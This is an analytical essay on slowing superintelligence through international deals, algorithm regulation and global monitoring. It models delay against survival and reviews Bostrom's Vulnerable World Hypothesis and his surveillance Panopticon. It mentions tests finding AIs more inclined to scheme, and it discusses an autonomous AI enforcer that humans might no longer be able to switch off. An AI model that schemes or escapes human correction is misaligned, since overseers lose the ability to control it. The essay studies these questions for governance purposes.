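An author replied that limits on what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI is, though he was open to stricter rules if governments wanted them. Someone else asked what would happen if only American and Chinese officials knew the algorithm. Each government could then run it in secret, and the deal would hold only if both were too afraid to try. The critic conceded that extinction would probably still follow within about three years, but he valued any delay.

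The likelihood of such a discovery is disputed. One participant estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale computing, which would leave little for a small group to find. This estimate is compatible with Scher's evidence that many new methods come from very small experiments, because those methods may be useful only on thousands of chips. But it doesn't rule out a rare exception, and a single exception would be enough to undermine the slowdown.

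Another, more ordinary drawback of publishing everything is that people could use each new technique to improve the open-weight models they already have. Academics publish everything and still compete to discover things first, so transparency may not discourage research, even though it stops companies from keeping their discoveries to themselves. A participant in the discussion said that Romeo Dean, one of the authors, accepted on a podcast that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress has to come from regulation.

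### What inspectors can't settle

Regulating algorithms is much harder than counting chips because it means judging how researchers behave and what their methods do. The critic who wanted to scrap the chip industry imagined how this could go wrong. An Indian company publishes a vague paper about a dataset that makes its AI more pleasant to use. Academics notice that the model also seems cleverer, although its benchmark scores don't show it. The American regulator has 200 staff, a quarter of whom joined out of concern that an ocean data centre was harming fish. By the time it has spoken to its Indian counterpart, companies in Europe and the United States have copied the method. Months later, a test suggests that the method makes AIs more inclined to scheme, and the president has to decide whether to threaten other countries because of that result.

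He concluded that such rules could slow progress by a factor of two at most, and that the least scrupulous companies would come out ahead. The story is invented, but each step resembles something regulators already struggle with. The authors might answer that capable AI assistants would help, but he had considered this and didn't believe they would cure the dysfunction.

Inspectors could also agree on the facts but have no way to decide what to do about them. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the scenario has no procedure for deciding what to forbid. Training practices become illegal when most nations think them unsafe, with each nation's opinion "weighted by bargaining clout". The critic argues that in practice the United States and China would threaten each other until one gave way. MIRI's draft at least has a procedure for complaints, but under Plan A an alarming test result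 could lead directly to a threat against data centres.

### Would either government sign?

Friedman's main objection is that a shared danger doesn't settle who gets what. Plan A appeals to China because Chinese companies would receive American research and have time to catch up. Those are the concessions Washington is least likely to make, but Beijing would see a deal that preserved the American lead as containment.

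*Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* adds that people who don't expect superintelligence soon should oppose the plan and say so. In their view, it would put an entire industry under foreign inspection to prevent something that isn't about to happen. The case for signing therefore depends on a forecast that many voters and officials reject.

The US and China have moved only slightly closer to a deal in 2026. In September, *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* (Campbell, 2026) argued that a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely but that cooperation on the most dangerous risks might be possible. After Trump and Xi met in November, Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" (jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*). The same week, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal published a warning that AI could develop goals of its own in an intelligence explosion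 and threaten human survival. The journal didn't call for a slowdown, and the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to train itself.

The deal may also come too late. Plan A puts it in 2029, a year before superintelligence would otherwise arrive, but Jurkovic's median date is early 2028. Plan A doesn't recommend waiting until 2029, and calls for something similar soon because it is unclear how much time remains. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, is very uncertain about the best strategy and asks for equally detailed scenarios of rival plans so that people can compare them.

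### How long should a delay be?

Waiting can make superintelligence safer, but the deal that makes waiting possible might fail disastrously in the meantime. A simple model shows how these two effects trade off. Let h be the chance in each year that the deal fails catastrophically. Suppose that superintelligence would carry a 50% risk of catastrophe if people built it now, and that D years of delay reduce this to 50% × e^(−D/10), so that the risk halves about every seven years. The chance of surviving both the wait and the launch is

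S(D) = (1 − h)^D × (1 − 0.5e^(−D/10)).

The inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured either of them.

| Delay | Survival if h = 0.1% | Survival if h = 1% | Survival if h = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 years | 66% | 64% | 54% |
| 10 years | 81% | 74% | 49% |
| 17 years | 89% | 77% | 38% |
| 30 years | 95% | 72% | 21% |
| 50 years | 95% | 60% | 8% |

The best delay is about 10 × ln(0.5 + 0.05/h) years. If h is 1%, the chance of survival peaks at about 77% with a delay of about 17 years. If h is 5%, it peaks at about 54% with a delay of about 4 years, and a ten-year delay like Plan A's is slightly worse than no delay. Once h reaches about 10%, any delay lowers the chance of survival.

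People who agree about alignment can still disagree about how long to wait, because they expect different things from governments. Someone who thinks a treaty could be almost perfectly stable should want to wait several decades, while someone who expects it to break down violently should want to wait a few years.

The model also shows that the chance of survival depends on what happens when a deal fails. With the paper's 48% chance of collapse or serious damage within ten years, a ten-year delay would leave a 42% chance of survival if every such failure were fatal, compared with 50% for no delay. If a failure instead meant only that somebody built superintelligence at once, at whatever level of risk research had reached by then, the chance of survival would rise to about 74% with the same failure rate. In this second version a longer delay never hurts, because people keep the safety research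 they have done even if the deal breaks.

Plan A is meant to bring us closer to the second case. A real collapse would probably fall between the two cases, since rivals in a hurry may ignore what the researchers have learned, and the collapse itself could start a war.

The model assumes that safety improves at the same rate whether or not researchers have powerful AIs to help them, which is the main point in dispute between advocates of Plan A and advocates of a complete halt. It also leaves out how a treaty's stability would change over time, as trust grew or cheating became easier. It doesn't account for danger that may never shrink however long people study alignment, such as deliberate misuse. And it measures only whether humanity survives, so it gives no weight to the people who die of ordinary causes during the wait.

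### Bostrom's count of the cost

About 170,000 people die every day, and in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) writes that an aligned superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. Yudkowsky and Soares say that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence, and Bostrom replies that everyone will also die if nobody builds it. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. Refusing the operation is also dangerous, and the patient may do best to wait for a better surgeon, but not for too long.

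His first calculation compares launching immediately with never launching. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Launching with a risk x of killing everyone therefore increases average life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below about 97%. The threshold depends heavily on the size of the benefit. If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people could expect 60, it would drop to 33%.

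Bostrom then assumes that safety improves with time. If the initial risk is low, people should usually launch as soon as possible, and if it is higher, the best delay is typically less than ten years. Very fast safety progress favours launching early because the danger soon disappears, and very slow progress does too because waiting achieves little. Valuing future years less than present ones lengthens the best delay somewhat, while assuming that life after launch will be much better shortens it. For many of the values he tries, the best course is to develop AGI quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

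The simple model above can include ordinary death, because for any one person it works just like h. A constant death rate of 2.5% a year gives people an average of 40 more years. If the deal itself carries no risk, a delay of about nine years gives a person the best chance of living to see a safe superintelligence, in line with Bostrom's results. Adding a 1% risk of catastrophic failure shortens that delay to between six and seven years.

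But a constant death rate exaggerates the number of deaths in the first years of waiting. At that rate, 22% of people would die in the first ten years, while 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.8% of the world's population a year, or roughly 8% in ten years. Most people alive now are far from old age and could wait a decade with little risk. At 0.8% a year, the best delay in the simple model is about 19 years, or 12 with the additional 1% risk.

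Bostrom considers only people who already exist and leaves future generations for later work, though he notes that most earlier studies included them. His 2003 paper found that even very long delays could be worthwhile for future generations if they reduce existential risk. A reader who gives future people much weight can accept every calculation in the new paper and still want to wait for decades.

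Supporters of Plan A argue instead that a slowdown need not postpone the medical benefits for long. Alexander expects the genius-level AIs of the 2030s to cure cancer by 2035, before anyone builds a superintelligence. If he's right, the death rate would fall during the delay, and each further year of waiting would do less harm. Plan A also resembles Bostrom's preferred course, since both would develop very capable AI and then pause before the last step. But Bostrom's developers would get there quickly, and a developer that had just won a race by a few months might not be able to risk even a brief pause.

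In his model, never launching is the best choice, even for people alive today, if the initial risk is extremely high and safety work barely reduces it. Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly that pessimistic about present methods, though they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay and with the help of people whose intelligence has been greatly enhanced.

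## Permanent global monitoring

A treaty or a slowdown protects people only while governments keep to it. The strictest version of the duration test requires a standing system that stops every dangerous project for as long as anyone could start one. If alignment proved impossible, or possible but easy to skip, the system might have to run forever. Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) contains the best-known argument for such a system, though it deals with dangerous technology in general and mentions AI only in passing.

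### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. The balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck. It also can't put a ball back after drawing it.

A nuclear bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Governments could close physics departments, but students would guess the reason, and scientists abroad would make the same discovery. Police could confiscate glass and batteries, but some people would hide theirs.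 In his optimistic version, attackers destroy many cities, and the survivors live without glass or electricity under constant police raids.

His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
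- The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems that involve vital security interests.
- People and states have many different motives, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The hypothesis covers disasters well short of extinction. He leaves open whether it is true, but thinks nobody should be confident that it is false.

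He distinguishes four types of vulnerability.

| Type | How the devastation happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Well-meaning people use a technology with a hidden danger | A physics experiment unexpectedly destroys the planet |
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes easy for individuals or small groups | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | A few powerful actors can cause devastation and have incentives to do it | A nuclear first strike that leaves the attacker safe |
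| 2b | A great many actors each do slight damage that adds up | Global warming several times worse than the real thing |

A race to superintelligence can belong to Type 2a, because the leading developer may have to choose between launching an unsafe AI and losing its lead to someone less careful. This applies if only a few companies and states can build superintelligence. If the number of chips required keeps falling, the danger moves towards Type 1. It would then be worse in one respect than nuclear bombs that were easy to make, because few people want to blow up a city, but someone who only wants to make money could build a misaligned AI by accident.

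### Why Bostrom turns to policing and global governance

Bostrom considers several milder remedies and finds most of them too weak. For example, he estimates that halving the number of people who want mass destruction would cut the Type 1 risk by only 5–10%. Nobody knows whether it would take one such person, a thousand or a million to bring down civilisation with a given technology. If that number is equally likely to fall in any tenfold step of the range, halving the number of such people covers only 0.3 of a step, which is 10% of a three-step range and 5% of a six-step range.

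Bostrom thinks that giving up technological progress altogether would itself be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would stagnate permanently. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* objects that it isn't clear why anyone must assume continued development, and that not many people want to cause a global catastrophe. The objection about motives is weak, since Bostrom's argument needs only a few such people. The objection about development matters more for AI. Bostrom accepts that people could give up particularly dangerous lines of research, and a ban on superintelligence would leave most other invention alone, though somebody would still have to enforce it.

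The kind of enforcement needed depends on the type of vulnerability. In Type 2a, the danger comes from states and other powerful actors, so the world needs a body that can hold every state to a ban. It does little good for each state to watch its own citizens more closely. Type 1 requires police who can intercept almost anyone. It also requires global governance, because one state that refused to police its citizens could let the catastrophe happen. Bostrom concludes that with both such policing and global governance, the world could withstand most vulnerabilities and safely continue to develop technology.

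### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom illustrates very intensive policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", named after a prison design in which one guard can see into every cell. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag uploads encrypted video and sound, which AI interprets in real time. When the AI detects something suspicious, it sends the feed to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may take the tag off only where other sensors cover the area. Software blurs intimate body parts, and AI and humans oversee the officers.

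If the price fell to about $140 per person per year, monitoring all eight billion people would cost about $1.1 trillion a year, less than 1% of world output. He thinks the system might even save money by nearly eliminating many crimes.

Reliability is a harder problem than cost. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million, or at least 8,000 people, would commit mass destruction whatever the punishment. If each of them made one attempt and the system stopped 99.9% of attempts, eight would succeed. Civilisation might survive the loss of eight cities, but a single success would end it if the technology killed everyone, as many people fear superintelligence would.

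Bostrom chose the Orwellian names deliberately, to remind readers how else a government could use the tags. A reader of the working paper, commenting in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis Nick Bostrom's new paper*, wanted him to reconsider the passage before publication, but he kept it. In a discussion of *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, someone complained that critics often misread Bostrom. According to this commenter, he calls mass surveillance necessary only if a single malicious use of a biological weapon could kill billions. This defence goes slightly too far. Bostrom writes at the start of his paper that a general ability to deal with inventions that let individuals cause mass destruction would require real-time worldwide surveillance, though this claim does depend on such inventions existing.

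He doesn't say whether anyone should build the system, all things considered. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, help an intolerant majority impose its views, and make people guarded and conventional. If a harmful ideology captured a world government, the rulers might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better way to live. He says he discusses these dangers only briefly because they are well known, not because they are unimportant.

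He argues for preparing early because a surveillance system takes years to build, while a blogger could publish a recipe for mass destruction tomorrow. Governments might then have only hours or days to respond. They could build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off, but he admits that this "turnkey totalitarianism" is risky even if nobody intends to switch it on. He adds that starting carefully in calm times might prevent a more dangerous project started in a panic.

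### Collapse and capture

A permanent monitoring system has to guard against abuse by its own operators. Bostrom suggests "structured transparency", in which several independent parties must give permission before the system can operate, and each official sees only the information needed for a decision. However, a party that can block abuse can also block a response to a real emergency.

Suppose there are five such parties and they act independently. Over some period, each has a 10% chance of falling under the control of people who want to abuse the system. In a real emergency, each has a 95% chance of agreeing in time. These figures are invented.

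| Parties that must agree | Chance that abusers control enough of them | Chance that a real emergency gets no response |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 41% | Almost zero |
| Any three | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| All five | 0.001% | 23% |

Requiring three parties works fairly well on both counts, but real parties aren't fully independent. A popular ideology or a dominant country could win over several of them at once.

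The system would also have to survive changes of government. The United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran three years after signing it, and Bostrom warns that by the time one reluctant country is ready to join an agreement, another may have changed its mind. A monitoring body strong enough to stop any country from leaving would avoid this problem, but governments would find it very hard to correct that body if it went wrong.

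Let a be the chance each year that the system collapses, and b the chance that somebody captures it and can never be removed. The chance that it still works properly after T years is

(1 − a − b)^T.

With a at 0.2% and b at 0.1%, this is 86% after fifty years and 22% after five hundred. If the two rates never change, the system eventually fails, and in one case out of three the result is permanent tyranny. *What is existential security* explains that Ord's definition of existential risk includes unrecoverable dystopia as well as extinction and unrecoverable collapse. A permanent tyranny would therefore be the kind of catastrophe the system was supposed to prevent.

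Giving the enforcers more power may not make the system safer. If new powers halved the yearly chance of collapse to 0.1% but tripled the chance of capture to 0.3%, the total yearly risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.4%. AI could also make a captured system last longer. Past dictators relied on soldiers and officials who could refuse to obey, but Bostrom imagines a centralised AI police force that could reliably suppress any resistance.

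### Could people still reflect freely?

The stable period is meant to let people think before they make lasting decisions. In March 2020, a forum moderator invited questions for Ord about *The Precipice*, and one participant asked whether humanity might have to lock certain things in to reach existential security, and so never get the chance for a long reflection. Bostrom's policing and global governance, for example, might lead to permanent totalitarianism or, less dramatically, make extreme caution a lasting norm and stifle free thought.

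Ord's definitions partly answer this. He counts an unrecoverable dystopia as an existential catastrophe, so a world trapped in one hasn't reached existential security, however well protected it is against AI. He also doesn't ask for zero risk, so his plan can accept some danger in exchange for freedom. But the definitions don't explain how to get the protection without the dystopia, and they leave out the milder case in which people are allowed to speak freely but are afraid to.

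That milder case could seriously harm the reflection, because people who know that everything they say is on record may keep to safe opinions. Ord said in a 2020 interview that the reflection should aim for conclusions people would still agree with in a thousand years, and that today's political debate falls well short of what this would require. The philosopher Will MacAskill points out that even Aristotle defended slavery, and that people today probably believe things just as terrible. Discovering such mistakes usually requires somebody to say something that most others find outrageous.

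People also disagree about how much the authorities would have to forbid. MacAskill has imagined ten billion people spending 10,000 years debating what is valuable. One commenter on Aird's *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020), a collection of writing on the idea, asked how anything short of a totalitarian world government could stop individuals from acting on their own for that long. Aird replied that people would have to refrain only from actions that might turn out to be major, irreversible mistakes, and could still do minor things and things that are clearly good. He didn't think anyone had a detailed answer to how the world would prevent the dangerous actions, but he took some comfort from the thought that a civilisation that had got as far as a long reflection would probably have found one.

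Building a superintelligence is an obvious thing to ban, but enforcing the ban for 10,000 years would be extraordinarily difficult. To have a 95% chance of lasting that long, a monitoring system would need a yearly failure rate of at most about 1 in 195,000, compared with 1 in 1,000 for a fifty-year stable period. Aird suspects that the reflection will take less than 10,000 years, and there is a strong case for keeping it short if it depends on such a system.

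### Who would speak for humanity?

Researchers in security studies worry instead that a system built to protect humanity would mainly serve the people who run it. In *Existential security: Safeguarding humanity or globalising power?*, Hobson and Corry (2023) respond to the international relations scholar Nathan Sears, who used "existential security" differently from Ord, to mean security policy that puts the survival of humanity first.

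Sears drew on securitisation theory, which describes how people justify exceptional measures by calling something an existential threat to an object they value. In national security, that object is usually a state. Hobson and Corry doubt that anyone can make humanity that object without also adopting the habits of national security. Somebody has to decide who speaks for humanity, what threatens it and which measures are justified. They fear that a global security elite would make these decisions within the existing hierarchy of states, and might pursue "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity".

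They also distinguish a threat, which is direct and looming, from a risk, which is a condition that could make harm possible later. An army at the border is a threat that ends if the army withdraws. But there are always more possible future harms, so a policy of securing people against them can keep expanding. They consider *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* the most dramatic example so far of where such a policy leads.

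Their criticism doesn't show that the danger from AI is small or offer another way to contain it, and it overstates Bostrom's support for surveillance. But they are right about a weakness of any real ban. There is no agreed definition of a dangerous AI, and a country that sets the limit at the level of its own best model can make its lead permanent. Bostrom even writes that, for his argument, it would in theory be enough for one superpower to become dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency. A partial safeguard would be to require the states that run the monitoring to open their own data centres to inspectors on the same terms as everyone else.

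### Monitoring chips instead of people

Many of these dangers come from watching people, which a ban on dangerous AI may not require. Bostrom thinks restricting materials is useless when the ingredients, such as glass and batteries, are everywhere, but works very well against some other threats. In biotechnology, he suggests, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so nobody else would need a DNA synthesis machine. Inspections of registered AI chips, like those in MIRI's draft treaty, follow the same principle and would not require monitoring what people say at home.

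A tyrant would get much less out of this system than out of the Panopticon, because a register of chips wouldn't show who had criticised the regime in private. The system would still give its operators considerable power, since they could cut off a company or a country from AI services it had come to depend on.

The monitoring can stay this narrow only while dangerous AI requires many chips. If it requires 100,000 today and the number halves every year, a single chip will be enough in about seventeen years. Inspectors would then have to watch home computers, and the system would resemble the Panopticon, in which officials can look at what everyone types. If a ban on research slowed the decline to a tenth of that speed, it would take about 170 years to reach one chip. Enforcing the ban would still require surveillance of people, since inspectors would have to track what scientists work on,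 but it would cover perhaps tens of thousands of specialists instead of eight billion people.

Narrow monitoring could therefore avoid most of the dangers for decades, and possibly for much longer if the research ban worked. It is much better suited to protecting a stable period than to lasting forever. Bostrom similarly warns that targeted measures in general protect only against particular dangers, and perhaps only for a time.

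### Human institutions or an AI enforcer

A ban that has to last for centuries might be easier for an AI to enforce than for people. Officials retire, take bribes and lose interest when nothing happens for decades. An AI could watch every site at once and follow the same rules throughout. But if it had a flaw, every copy would probably share it, whereas inspectors from different countries make different mistakes and can refuse an order that seems wrong.

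The alignment required depends on how much the AI does by itself. An AI that only reports unusual power use to human inspectors doesn't need much, because people can check its reports and replace it. An AI that enforces the ban on its own, with nobody able to overrule it, would have to meet much stricter conditions:

- It recognises dangerous projects, including kinds that nobody foresaw, and leaves harmless research alone.
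- It uses no more force than necessary and doesn't take on other tasks.
- It accepts a legitimate decision to change or end the ban, but refuses orders from anyone who has seized control.
- It keeps these goals however often it is updated, and hostile AIs can't defeat or corrupt it.

Deciding what counts as legitimate may be the hardest part. If the AI obeys whoever holds the controls, a coup gives the plotters command of the whole system. If it obeys nobody, one generation's ban binds all later ones, even after people have learned to build a superintelligence safely.

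The enforcer wouldn't need to know what kind of future is best. In the interviews Aird collected, MacAskill says it would be reckless to tell even well-controlled AIs to work out what is right and then do it. He would have AIs supply arguments and people make the judgements, perhaps with more decisions handed to AIs gradually over a very long period. One participant in Ord's question session thought an aligned AGI would leave little need for human reflection, so most reflection had to happen before it arrived. That follows if people let the AGI decide what to value, but an AI that only enforced a ban would leave open the question of what to value.

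Such an enforcer would need less than a complete understanding of human values, but it would still be an autonomous AI with power over every government. Building one is close to the problem MIRI wanted researchers to solve during the stable period, so the enforcer can't protect that period from the start. Human institutions would have to provide that protection until researchers had built and tested the enforcer. People would then have to decide whether they trusted it enough to give up the power to switch it off.
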